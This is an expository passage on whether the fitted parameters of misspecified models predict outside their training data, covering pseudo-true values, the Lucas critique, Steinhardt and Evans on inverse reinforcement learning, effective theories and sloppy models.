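# Whether the fitted parameters of a wrong model predict behaviour outside its training data

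## What is fitted when the model is wrong

A statistical model is a family of possible descriptions of a system. Its parameters are the numbers that pick out one member of the family, and fitting the model means choosing the parameter values that best match some data. The textbook theory of fitting assumes that one member of the family is true, but usually none is. For example, a model may represent a curve as a straight line, or everything a person cares about as a single score. Fitting such a model still produces parameter values, and people use them to predict what the system will do under conditions they have not observed. Whether they should is an old question in statistics and economics, and it matters now to researchers who want machines to learn what people want by watching what they do. Some of these researchers think the parameters of a wrong model are worthless outside the data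 used to fit them. Others think the parameters often predict well enough to be useful, or that whether they do depends on what stays constant when conditions change.

### Well-specified and misspecified models

A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true behaviour of the system, and misspecified otherwise. Models are usually misspecified. In *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, Shalizi allows that a statistician may at some point have written down a completely correct model, but thinks it would be stupid to assume that this is common.

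A model that is wrong in one respect can still be right in another. For example, if the average of y rises in a straight line with x, a fitted line has a meaningful slope even when the model describes the scatter around the line badly. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) therefore defines "well-specified" for each fitted quantity separately. A quantity is well-specified if its value does not depend on which inputs happened to occur in the data. Otherwise its value is a compromise between those that would suit different inputs.

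### The best-fit value

A wrong model has no true parameter value for the fit to approach, but in most cases the fit still approaches something definite. To say what, statisticians use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones. Write g for the true distribution of the data and f for the model's. The divergence is

D(g‖f) = E_g[log g(X) − log f(X)],

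where E_g stands for the average over data X that the real process generates. In words: take each outcome as often as it really occurs, compare its true probability with its probability under the model on a logarithmic scale, and average the differences. The result is zero if the two distributions agree and positive if they do not. It is large when the model gives a tiny probability to something that happens often. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping f and g generally changes it.

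Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) connect this to fitting. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, picks the parameter θ that makes the observed data most probable, which is the same as maximising the average of log f(X|θ) over the data. As the data grow, this average approaches its expected value, which equals E_g[log g(X)] minus the divergence of the model from the truth. The term E_g[log g(X)] does not contain θ, so maximising the total means minimising the divergence. In the limit, maximum likelihood therefore finds the θ with the smallest divergence from the truth. Statisticians call this best-fit value the "pseudo-true value".

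Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gave the Bayesian version of the result by studying where beliefs about a parameter end up as evidence accumulates. They close in on the true value when the model is correct, but Berk showed that with an incorrect model they end up within a set of values that may have more than one member, and they need not settle within it. For example, suppose a model of a fair coin allows only two chances of heads, 25% and 75%. Both are equally far from the truth, and each toss multiplies or divides the odds between them by three, so the odds never settle.

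White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, credits Berk and Peter Huber with first asking, independently, what estimates converge to when the model is wrong. White combined their answers in one framework for maximum likelihood and made the divergence central to it. White also warned that the estimate's limit, though well defined, may not be the quantity the researcher wanted. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, later proved for a much wider class of models that beliefs concentrate near the values with the smallest divergence.

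### A line fitted to a parabola

Suppose the truth is y = x² and someone fits a straight line to it, an example from Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*. Let the inputs x fall evenly between a and b. The divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread σ is the squared gap between their averages divided by 2σ². So for a line with normal noise of fixed spread, the best fit is the line with the smallest mean squared gap from the curve.

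The slope of that line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. If m is the midpoint (a + b)/2 and u is x − m, then x² = m² + 2mu + u². The term m² is constant, and u² has zero covariance with u because u is distributed symmetrically around zero. Only 2mu contributes, so the slope is 2m, or a + b. The line also passes through the average point. The average of x² is (a² + ab + b²)/3, so the intercept is (a² + ab + b²)/3 − (a + b)²/2 = −(a² + 4ab + b²)/6.

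| Range of x in the data | Slope | Intercept | Typical (root-mean-square) error inside the range | Prediction at x = 3 (truth: 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | −0.17 | 0.07 | 2.83 |
| 2 to 3 | 5 | −6.17 | 0.07 | 8.83 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The lines for [0, 1] and [2, 3] fit their own data equally well, but their slopes differ by a factor of five. Each slope depends on both the parabola and the range of inputs. When the data are centred on zero, the slope is zero, and the line predicts y no better than ignoring x would. In a simulation of this case, UChicago Pol Methods' *The CEF and Best Linear Predictor* reports a mean squared error of 0.401 for the fitted line, 0.401 for the average of y, and 0.312 for the true curve.

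The vertical gap between curve and line is (x − m)² − w²/12, where w is the width of the data range. The gap never exceeds w²/6 inside the range, but outside the range it grows roughly with the square of the distance from the midpoint. Halving w cuts the typical error inside the range to a quarter, so a narrow range makes almost any smooth curve look straight. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) make the same point in *Models as Approximations I* about real data, where noise can hide the curvature completely. They also state the general rule that the best-fit slope depends on where the inputs fall if and only if the true curve is not straight.

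A wrong model can score well on standard measures of fit even when it approximates the true relationship poorly. In *The Truth about Linear Regression*, Shalizi (2024) fitted lines to noisy data from y = √x over several ranges of x. The share of the variation in y that the line accounted for (R²) was 0.92 for inputs between 0 and 1 and 0.77 for inputs between 2 and 3. It was highest, at 0.96, for a single line fitted to all the data, although that line was not a good approximation anywhere.

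Analysts can also mistake this dependence on inputs for a finding about people. In *Assumption Lean Regression*, Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) imagine an industry where income rises with education along the same curve for men and women (this is Richard Berk, not the Robert Berk of 1966). If the two groups have different levels of education, straight lines fitted to each will have different slopes. An analyst could easily conclude that employers reward women's education differently, when the groups differ only in how much education they have.

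### Why more data does not help

Overfitting, a more familiar way for a model to fail on new cases, happens when the model is too flexible for the amount of data and fits the noise. More data fixes this because the noise averages out.

The line fitted to the parabola has the opposite problem because it is too rigid, and this problem can arise without any noise. Ten observations between 0 and 1 give a slope of roughly 1, and a million give a slope extremely close to 1. The prediction at x = 3 converges to 2.83, which is 6.17 below the true value, so the extra data only increase confidence in a wrong prediction. Testing on held-out data from between 0 and 1 would not reveal the error either.

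Model discrepancy is the prediction error that comes from the model's structure, which more data of the same kind does not remove. For the line fitted on [0, 1], it is the typical error of 0.07 inside that range. Transfer error is the error of a model fitted in one setting and tested in another without refitting. On inputs between 2 and 3, the same line has a typical transfer error of 4.16, 56 times as large as its error on [0, 1].

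### Effective parameters

An effective parameter is a best-fit value that people knowingly use to summarise many details the model leaves out. The 9.8 m/s² of school physics is one. *Parameters inference and model reduction for the Single-Particle Model* (2019) gives another example, from lithium-ion batteries. When researchers simplify the battery model by dropping parameters that hardly affect its predictions, the fitted "resistance" is no longer the battery's actual resistance, because its value also depends on two other parameters in the original model. It can still be used to predict the battery's behaviour, but taking the battery apart and measuring the resistance would probably give a different number.

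Physics often summarises microscopic detail in a few parameters. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) gives the example of particles moving at random. Very different rules for how the particles hop produce the same bell-shaped spread, which can be described by its mean and width. Physicists can calculate such parameters from a finer theory or fit them to experiments, as the review *Emergence* (2025) notes, and the resulting theory holds over a particular range of scales. Calling a best-fit value "effective" therefore describes how people use it but does not establish how far outside the training data it will predict well.

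### Three ways of leaving the data behind

The training regime is the range of conditions covered by the data used to fit the model. A system can leave this range in different ways, and the differences matter for the rest of this report.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and outputs stays the same. Fitting the parabola on [0, 1] and predicting at x = 3 is covariate shift, since y equals x² throughout. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that, for a large class of well-specified models, ordinary maximum likelihood on the old data predicts the new cases as well as any method can, up to a constant factor. This guarantee does not hold when the model is misspecified, because the best fit for the old inputs may not be the best fit for the new ones.

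A change of mechanism is a change in how inputs produce outputs. For example, a new tax may alter what shoppers buy at a given shelf price. Even a well-specified model can fail after such a change, since its parameters described the old mechanism. Whether a change counts as a change of mechanism or as covariate shift depends on which variables the model includes. Shalizi gives an example in which y is the sum of x and an unmeasured variable z, plus a little noise. When the correlation between x and z went from 0.1 to −0.1, the fitted slope on x fell from 1.2 to 0.79 in samples of 100 points. The distribution of x and the way x and z together produce y had not changed, but the mechanism appears to have changed to anyone who records only x and y.

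The last way inputs can leave the training regime is that someone chooses them by optimising the fitted model. Suppose a person wants y to be as low as possible, can set x anywhere from −3 to 3, and trusts the line fitted on [0, 1]. The line slopes upward, so the person picks x = −3 and expects y to be −3.17. The real value is 9, the highest in the range, while the true minimum is at x = 0. This is strictly still covariate shift, because the parabola has not moved, but the shift is not random. Minimising the fitted line led the person to the end of the range where the line's error is largest.

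### Rewards, choices and what the fit is for

Human preferences are a latent variable, which researchers must infer because they cannot observe it. They commonly represent preferences by a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number for how much an agent wants it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers this function from the agent's actions. It needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how rewards produce actions, because the same action could come from a strong desire competently pursued or from a mistake. The usual assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose an action with reward R with probability proportional to exp(βR), where β sets how reliably they pick the better option. For a choice between two items this gives the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that A is preferred to B depends only on the difference between their rewards.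 If people procrastinate or copy their neighbours in ways that no combination of reward and β reproduces, the model is misspecified and the inferred reward is a best-fit value.

How much that matters depends on what the model is used for. Someone who only wants to predict behaviour can compare predictions with what people do, and a reward that predicts their choices correctly is good enough, regardless of what it corresponds to in their heads. Even then, a good fit to one set of data may not mean good predictions elsewhere. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out, for example, that a good fit does not by itself show that a model's calibration will carry over to a new hospital.

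Good predictions do not guarantee that a model has recovered the real latent variable. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) shows that the best-fit value can differ from the quantity of interest even when researchers know the distribution of the data exactly. One of the paper's cases applies, for example, to a job-training scheme that offers places at random. An economist wants to know the scheme's average effect on everyone, but a standard method that assumes the same effect for all can instead estimate the average effect on people who joined because they were offered a place. If those people benefit more than the rest, the estimate is too high for the population, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

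Guiding action is a separate use, since a decision depends on how the world responds to choices that people may never have tried. Andrews and his co-authors asked when a Bayesian decision-maker should act as if the best-fit value were the true one. In the linear problems they studied, this required prior beliefs that treat the misspecification as negligible, and that still treat it as being as small as possible after the data show the model to be badly wrong. The result no longer held after small changes to those beliefs. They could instead recommend an interval centred on the best-fit value, which widens as the model's misfit to the data grows.

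## The view that fitted values say nothing beyond their data

A wrong model can still have well-defined best-fit values, but sceptics argue that these depend on the model and the data as much as on the system, and that a good fit gives no reason to trust them under new conditions. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt makes this case for models of human preferences. Decades earlier, the economist Robert Lucas made a similar case about models of national economies.

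### Steinhardt's argument

Machine-learning methods are good at predicting things that appear in the data, such as the label on an image. But people often want to know things that are never in the data, such as what a new policy would do or what a person values. If the model is well specified, fitting it for prediction also answers these questions, because with enough data the fit recovers the true parameter value.

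Steinhardt first argues that a misspecified model has no true parameter value to recover. Suppose researchers want to know whether smoking causes cancer, and look at the weight a fitted model gives to a person's smoking history. If no setting of the model is correct, there is no correct weight to compare the fitted one with. The researchers could call the best-predicting weight the correct one, but that weight depends on the data, as the slope of the line fitted to the parabola did. A weight can also predict well without reflecting any cause.

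A shopper really does prefer some drinks to others, whereas the slope of a line through a parabola corresponds to nothing real. Steinhardt accepts that a latent variable can have a true value even when the model is wrong, but denies that fitting the model will find it. Researchers usually choose the parameters that best predict people's choices, then use the fitted model to infer which utilities (numbers for how much a person wants each option) probably lay behind each choice. Neither step compares the utilities with anything except the choices. Steinhardt calls it a "notational sleight of hand" to treat the result as the person's utility function just because the researchers gave it that name. The person may not even have preferences that a utility function can represent.

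The fitted utilities predict choices well in conditions like those in the data, but Steinhardt sees no reason to expect them to do so in very different conditions, especially after someone intervenes. He would rather judge a value by its predictions across many different conditions.

### Cold drinks on warm days

Steinhardt illustrates the argument with a model of which drinks people buy. The model may include each drink's price and other attributes, but it leaves out the temperature, and people want cold drinks more on warm days. He expects the omission to distort the fitted utilities in several ways at once. If another recorded variable is correlated with temperature, its fitted effect will include the effect of temperature. For example, if a shop puts out parasols only on warm days, the fitted model will predict that putting them out in January would increase iced tea sales. The fit may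 also make the utilities more uncertain, or move them closer together, so that choices that depended on the weather appear random in the model.

An invented example shows how the utilities move together. Suppose that every customer chooses a cold drink over a hot one 90% of the time on warm days and 30% of the time on cool days, and that half the days are warm, so customers choose the cold drink 60% of the time overall. In a Bradley–Terry model the difference in utility between two options is the logarithm of the odds, so the fitted difference is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The real difference is 2.20 on warm days and −0.85 on cool days. The fitted value matches neither of these, nor their average of 0.67. In a summer when 80% of days are warm, customers choose the cold drink 78% of the time, and the fitted difference triples to 1.27 although nobody's tastes have changed.

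Mistakes about drinks do little harm, but Steinhardt thinks the same problem arises in timber auctions. A seller choosing between auction designs needs to know how much the bidders value the timber to predict their bids under different rules. A utility function that reproduces their past bids may not be good enough for that.

### Procrastination and dull work

Steinhardt and Evans studied cases where inverse reinforcement learning uses a wrong model of behaviour. Sometimes the model is wrong about what a person knows. For example, someone who walks to a café that has already closed probably wanted a drink, but a model that assumes people know everything relevant implies that they wanted a walk.

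In their main example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing it brings a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day she delays. Alice waits until the last day, whereas an optimal agent would do the work on the first day if R was large enough, and otherwise never.

Steinhardt and Evans inferred R, how much Alice cared about finishing the task, from her behaviour under two models. The first assumed that she acts optimally, with some random noise. The second also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to weigh today's costs and benefits much more heavily than those even slightly later. After Alice had waited six days, the first model made it almost certain that she cared less about the task than about avoiding the work. When she finally did it, the estimate of R returned almost to where it had been before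 any observations, because the model's best explanation for the whole sequence was a lot of noise. The second model never led to a confident conclusion that Alice did not care.

The first model's predictions are also poor. After six days, it implies that Alice will almost certainly miss the deadline. After nine days, it implies that she behaves erratically, although she would probably treat the next deadline much the same way.

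Alice's behaviour eventually contradicts the wrong model, but in another of their examples the data hardly count against the wrong reward. Someone spends 99 days on dull work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys dull work predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all of them, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal and gets two days wrong, it predicts only 98% correctly and so fits the data less well than the model with the wrong goal.

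The problem remains if we score the models' probabilities instead of counting their correct guesses. Maximum likelihood is equivalent to minimising a total loss, where the loss for each day is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Suppose the model with the wrong reward gives dull work a 99% chance every day. Its loss is about 0.01 on each of the first 99 days and 4.61 on day 100, for a total of 5.60. A model with the right goal might predict day 100 with certainty but give dull work only a 94% chance on each earlier day, because it is vague about the person's routine. Its total loss is 6.13, so it again scores worse than the model with the wrong reward.

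The wrong reward barely lowers predictive accuracy, because accuracy weights each situation by how often it occurs in the data. The two rewards lead to clearly different predictions on only one day in 100, so small errors on the other days can outweigh that difference. The difference may matter much more under new conditions. If a shortcut to the goal appears, for example, the model with the wrong reward predicts that the person will carry on with the dull work.

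Steinhardt and Evans consider the reply that the details of a person's behaviour would reveal their goal. Someone studying for an exam probably reads differently from someone reading for pleasure, and a model with the right goal should predict those differences better. They find this reasonable, but cite a precedent against it from language modelling. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that predicted each word from just the previous few words did better than models that used the trees. The trees seemed to matter mainly in uncommon sentences. This precedent is weaker now than when they wrote. Modern neural networks predict text far better than those simple models did, and handle long and complicated sentences well, without having the trees built in. With enough data and a flexible enough model, rare cases can influence the fit.

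### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s, many economists were using large statistical models of the economy to advise governments. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that simulations with these models could not, even in principle, give useful information about what a new policy would do. The models' coefficients summarised the decisions of households and firms, and those decisions depended partly on what policy they expected. A new policy would change their expectations, and therefore their decisions and the coefficients.

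Lucas acknowledged that the models were good at short-term forecasting, but did not think this showed they could evaluate policies. Forecasters often refitted their equations, adjusted them after a run of errors in the same direction, and ignored data from before 1947. These habits make sense if the coefficients drift over time. They can keep forecasts accurate for a few quarters, but do not help predict the effects of a policy over many years.

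One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Many economists took this to mean that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas told the story in terms of output, which usually rises when unemployment falls. In his model, suppliers can see the price of their own goods but not the general level of prices. When their own price rises, they cannot tell whether demand for their goods has grown or all prices are rising, so they produce somewhat more. Output therefore exceeds its trend only when inflation is higher than people expected:

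output relative to trend = b × (inflation − expected inflation).

For example, suppose b is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2%. A year with 4% inflation then brings output 1% above trend. An economist who records only inflation and output will find a stable line: output relative to trend equals 0.5 × inflation − 1. According to this line, permanent inflation of 6% will keep output 2% above trend. But people will come to expect 6%, and output will return to trend while inflation stays at 6%.

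Policy can change b too. In Lucas's model, b is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²). Here τ² measures how much prices vary between markets, and σ² measures how much the general price level varies around what people expected. If policy makes inflation more erratic, σ² rises, and suppliers respond less to a rise in their own price because it is more likely to be part of general inflation. For example, if σ² starts equal to τ² and then triples, b falls by half.

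These effects can be large. Other economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by assuming that firms thought it permanent. Lucas considered a credit that typically lasted one year and then disappeared for five. Firms that understood this pattern would have a reason to invest while the credit was available. By his rough calculation, each time the credit came into force, the capital these firms wanted would rise about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied.

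Steinhardt's line fitted to a parabola fails under covariate shift, whereas Lucas was concerned with a change of mechanism. He argued that even if a model's coefficients were exactly right before a change of policy, the change itself would make them wrong. But the failures have a similar source. The economists' models left out people's expectations, just as the model of drinks left out the temperature, and in both cases the fitted values depended on the omitted variable.

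### How much the critique matters in practice

Lucas's critique led many economists to build models from "deep" parameters, such as people's tastes and the available technology, which they hoped would stay the same when policy changed. But Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined the articles that cited Lucas and found almost none with empirical evidence that the critique mattered in practice. The tests may have been too weak. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which the critique was quantitatively important and found that a standard test could not detect this in small samples.

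Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, also used simulations, but to estimate how much the coefficients would move under realistic policy changes. In his simulated economies, people looked ahead and knew how the central bank set interest rates. After 30 years, the bank changed its rule by amounts similar to those economists had estimated for the United States. Rudebusch then fitted a simple model without expectations to the data from before and after the change. He tested whether the coefficients had changed, using a test that finds a change about 5% of the time when there is none. It found one in 6% of runs in the median case, and in 16% at most. The coefficients did change, but usually by too little to matter economically.

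This is evidence against the strongest form of the sceptical view, since a coefficient that barely moves still carries information about the new conditions. But the evidence covers policies similar to past ones, and Rudebusch warned that a model that had held up through past changes might be unsuitable for studying policies unlike those already tried. The results also depended on how strongly the economy responded to interest rates. When he roughly doubled that response, the test detected the change in up to 45% of runs.

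Deep parameters were not a reliable solution either. In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) found that some models with forward-looking consumers and firms were less stable across changes in US monetary policy than simpler models based on past values. A model can include expectations and still be wrong about how people form them or what people want.

Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010) showed in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique* that such a model can fit well and still fail badly. They simulated an economy of households with identical tastes but different wages and savings, then fitted a model with a single average household to the simulated data. The usual Bayesian comparison favoured this model over a more flexible statistical one by odds of nearly ten billion to one. Yet in the fitted model, changes in the average household's tastes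 accounted for a substantial part of the variation in employment, although no household's tastes had changed in the simulation.

The fitted parameters also changed with tax policy. For example, a cut in the tax on wages raised employment from 60% to about 64%. That left fewer people nearly indifferent about whether to work, so the fitted response of employment to wages fell. Chang and his co-authors used the model fitted under one policy to predict the effects of five others, and nearly all the true effects fell outside the 90% prediction intervals. The predictions were better for a higher tax on capital, which left employment and most of the fitted parameters almost unchanged.

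A model may still be good enough for choosing a policy even if its parameters change when the policy does. Cogley and Yagihashi (2011), in *Are DSGE Approximating Models Invariant to Shifts in Policy?*, simulated a central bank that used a wrong model of how firms set prices. The model's parameters were not strictly constant across policies, but it was still a useful guide to policy.

Evidence from real economies also suggests that expectations matter as much as Lucas thought. US inflation fell sharply in the early 1980s, after the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker tightened monetary policy. Nakamura (2022) contrasts two explanations. One is that inflation responded strongly to unemployment at the time, and that this response later weakened. The other is that the response was always modest, and that inflation fell because people came to expect less of it. The two are hard to separate using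 national data, but comparisons between states can help. For example, if Texas is in recession and Illinois is not, the difference in their inflation rates can help show the effect of unemployment, since both states have the same central bank. Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2022), in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, used such comparisons and found that the effect was small even in the early 1980s. They concluded that most of the fall in inflation came from changing expectations about long-run policy.

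### Whether a capable learner would switch models

A reader of Steinhardt's essay objected that a machine capable of learning human values would not keep fitting a straight line to an obvious parabola. It would try other curves, find that a parabola fits better, and keep expanding its set of models until one appeared well-specified.

This is a good objection to the parabola example, and Alice's case gives it some support, since inference worked better once the model allowed for procrastination. But Steinhardt and Evans already knew that people procrastinate and added that possibility to the model themselves. A learner without that knowledge needs some sign that its model is wrong, and the data may not provide one. In the simulation by Chang and his co-authors, the wrong model beat a more flexible one, so a learner that compared the two would have kept the wrong model. In the 99-day example,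 the usual measures of accuracy can even favour the wrong reward.

Even a learner that fits its data perfectly can be wrong outside them. Suppose it has data between 0 and 1 and correctly finds that y = x² there. A curve that follows x² up to 1 and is flat after that fits the data equally well, but gives 1 at x = 3 instead of 9. The learner can prefer the parabola because it is simpler, which will often be the right choice, but the data don't rule out the other curve. So a capable learner can correct errors that show up in its data, but has to rely on prior assumptions outside them.

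Better predictions may not be enough if the goal is to learn values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking under a wide range of conditions, even if an effective treatment became available. A reward function that gives smoking a high value predicts his behaviour well. But Bob may be addicted, or convinced that he would relapse, and not value smoking at all. Steinhardt and Evans think that standard methods would not find his true values even with unlimited data about what he would do in other circumstances. This is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to help Bob, but the fitted reward can still predict what he will do.

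### Whether the data are to blame

Another reader, Adhyyan Narang, argued that the real problem is limited data. A well-specified model can also fail in new conditions if it has too little data. In Narang's example, a flexible model classified ordinary cases well but failed on deliberately altered ones. A misspecified model may have plenty of data, but the data may not vary enough to determine the latent variable.

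Misspecification can cause such failures on its own, though Narang is right that it is not the only cause. Fitting two models to the same noiseless data from the parabola shows this. A straight line is badly wrong at x = 3, while a model that includes an x² term is exactly right, so the difference must come from the model.

More data of the same kind did not solve the problem for Chang and colleagues either. Even with 2,500 observations, equivalent to more than 600 years of quarterly records, several of their fitted parameters differed clearly between tax policies. More varied data would at least show that no single set of values suits every policy. But fitting the same model to all the policies at once can only produce a compromise between the values that suit each one.

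## The view that a best-fit value is real enough to use

Another reader of Steinhardt's essay, Chantiel, doubted that anyone could build a well-specified model of a person, since the model might have to include every neuron, but thought the value that performs best in a wrong model could reasonably count as the true one. Newtonian physics is wrong, yet someone who knows no other physics can meaningfully say that gravity at the Earth's surface is 9.8 m/s², because that value works best in their model. Physicists understand gravity well enough to calculate where this number works and where it fails.

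### Where 9.8 m/s² works

School physics treats the acceleration due to gravity, g, as a constant. According to Newton's law of gravitation, it falls with height h:

g(h) = g₀ × (R/(R + h))²,

where g₀ is the value at the ground, here 9.8 m/s², and R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km.

| Height | h/R | True g (m/s²) | 9.8 divided by true g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km (an airliner) | 0.0016 | 9.77 | 1.003 |
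| 400 km (the International Space Station) | 0.063 | 8.7 | 1.13 |
| 35,786 km (a geostationary satellite) | 5.6 | 0.22 | 44 |

The sceptics' claims about best-fit values are true of g. No constant is correct at every height, and the best one depends on the data. Measurements spread evenly between the ground and 10 km would give 9.78 m/s², and measurements between 300 and 400 km would give 8.81 m/s². But g hardly changes over the heights where most people live and work, so a constant value is still useful to them.

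An engineer can use the ratio h/R to predict, without measuring g at altitude, where 9.8 will be accurate enough. When h is much smaller than R, g is lower than at the ground by a fraction of about 2h/R, so an engineer who can tolerate a 1% error can use 9.8 up to about 32 km. At geostationary height the ratio is 5.6, which is far too large for 9.8 to be usable.

The constant leaves out latitude as well as height. At sea level, g is about 9.78 at the equator and 9.83 at the poles, a difference of 0.5%, which is more than the effect of climbing 10 km. Most of the difference comes from the Earth's spin, and the rest from its bulge around the equator. These effects are also small, because the outward effect of the spin at the equator is only about 1/290 of gravity's pull.

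A straight line can approximate a parabola well in the same way. The line fitted to y = x² on [0, 1] is 6.17 too low at x = 3, where the true value is 9. A line fitted on [100, 101] is also 6.17 too low at x = 103, but the true value there is 10,609, so the error is only 0.06%. From the middle of the fitted interval to the new point, the parabola's slope grows sixfold in the first case and by 2.5% in the second.

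Physicists can sometimes guess such a ratio before they have the better theory. *Introduction to Effective Field Theories in QCD* shows how with an apple near the ground. The apple's potential energy is written as a series in powers of h divided by some length, and the guess is that the coefficients will be neither very large nor very small. Newton's law confirms this, since every coefficient is 1 or −1 if the length is the Earth's radius. *Building light nuclei from neutrons, protons, and pions* gives the resulting formula for the energy needed to lift a mass m:

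energy = mgh × (1 − h/R + h²/R² − …).

The school formula, mgh, is the first term of the series. It is 6% too high at 400 km, and further terms quickly correct it. At geostationary height the terms keep growing, so adding more doesn't help. Someone still has to realise that the Earth's radius is the length that matters, which dropping apples from a tree would not reveal.

### Why details drop out

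Physicists call a theory that works within such limits an effective theory. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* follows the particle physicist Howard Georgi in defining it as an appropriate description of the important physics in a particular region of the physical world's parameters. Hartmann explains that if the omitted details belong to a very different scale of size or energy, a few of the theory's parameters contain their effects. Users of the theory don't need to know those details. For example, *Emergence* points out that astronomers use general relativity successfully although physicists have no accepted quantum theory of gravity.

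Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, showed how the details stop mattering in a model of particles hopping along a line. Seven parameters set the chances that a particle stays where it is or moves up to three places left or right. The researchers calculated how precisely an observer could estimate these parameters from the particles' positions. After one hop, the observer could estimate all seven equally well. After many hops, the positions gave information mainly about three combinations of the parameters: how fast the number of particles was changing, how fast they drifted and how fast they spread out.

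This happens because the hops average out. After t independent hops, the mean and variance of a particle's position are both t times those of a single hop, but its skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) is that of a single hop divided by √t. After 10,000 hops, only 1% of the original skewness remains. The small ratio here is the duration of one hop divided by the time until the particle is observed. Because this ratio is small, a chemist can predict how a dye spreads through water without knowing the shape of a water molecule. The same prediction would fail over a time as short as a few hops.

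### Stiff and sloppy parameters

The physicists James Sethna, Mark Transtrum, Benjamin Machta and their colleagues found that a few combinations of parameters also control the predictions of many models outside physics, including ones with no obvious separation of scales. They call these combinations "stiff" because a small change to one noticeably alters the predictions. The other combinations are "sloppy" and can change a great deal with little effect. A model is sloppy if its combinations range from very important to almost irrelevant.

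A mixture of two radioactive substances is a simple example. If it starts with one unit of each, the total remaining at time t is

y(t) = exp(−at) + exp(−bt),

where a and b are the decay rates. Suppose both rates are 1. At t = 0.5, the total is 1.213. If one rate is instead 0.8 and the other 1.2, the total is 1.219, which is only 0.5% higher. But if both rates are 1.2, the total is 1.098, almost 10% lower. For early measurements, the sum of the rates is therefore stiff and their difference is sloppy. Someone who measures the mixture only up to t = 0.5, with errors of a few per cent, can estimate the sum but not the individual rates.

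For larger models, researchers calculate how quickly the fit gets worse as the parameters move away from their best values. Near the best fit, the loss rises by approximately

½(λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …),

where each c is the change in one independent combination of parameters and each λ says how sensitive the predictions are to it. If one λ is a million times smaller than another, its combination can move 1,000 times as far for the same loss of fit. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models of biological systems. All were sloppy, and in all but one, the largest λ was more than a million times the smallest.

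Sloppiness explains how a model can predict well even when nobody knows its parameters. According to *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, the predictions will be well determined if they depend on the same stiff combinations as the data. Predictions for the radioactive mixture at t = 5 don't meet this condition, because the difference between the rates, which was sloppy at t = 0.5, has become stiff. The mixture with rates of 0.8 and 1.2 now has 54% more material left than the mixture with two rates of 1, because the slower substance makes up most of the total.

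The same review suggests a reason why sloppy models are so common. If a model produces smooth curves, fixing its output at a few times leaves little room for it to vary in between, however many parameters it has. The model then interpolates between observations. This is a reason to trust it for cases among those observed, but a much weaker reason to trust it for cases far outside them.

Some models are not sloppy. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of fitting a plane to data, where every combination of parameters matters about equally. So sloppiness is no reason to trust a simple linear fit such as Steinhardt's line.

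### A wrong model of a cell

The best-known success of a sloppy model is in cell biology. Brown, Hill and colleagues, in *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks*, studied a line of rat tumour cells that divide when exposed to one growth factor, EGF, but develop into something like nerve cells when exposed to another, NGF. Both growth factors activate a protein called Erk, EGF briefly and NGF for much longer. The researchers modelled the chain of reactions between the growth factors and Erk with 48 parameters, mostly reaction rates.

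The model was misspecified because it left out many known interactions between proteins. Brown and colleagues expected the fitted rates to absorb the effects of whatever was missing. Fitting to only 68 data points also left the rates very uncertain, by factors of between 50 and a million according to Andrew White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*.

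Brown and colleagues therefore collected 704 sets of parameters consistent with the data and made each prediction with all of them, instead of relying on a single best fit. If the sets agreed, the prediction was precise even though the parameters weren't. Otherwise, the model gave no useful prediction for that experiment.

The researchers had suspected that a protein called PI3K cut short the cells' response to EGF, so that blocking it would make the response last and turn the cells into nerve-like cells. To their surprise, the model predicted that this would not happen. When they then treated cells with a drug that blocks PI3K, the response to EGF stayed brief. The model also predicted that disabling the protein Ras would weaken only the early response to NGF, and that disabling another protein, Rap1, would weaken only the later response. Both predictions agreed with experiments that another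 group had already published.

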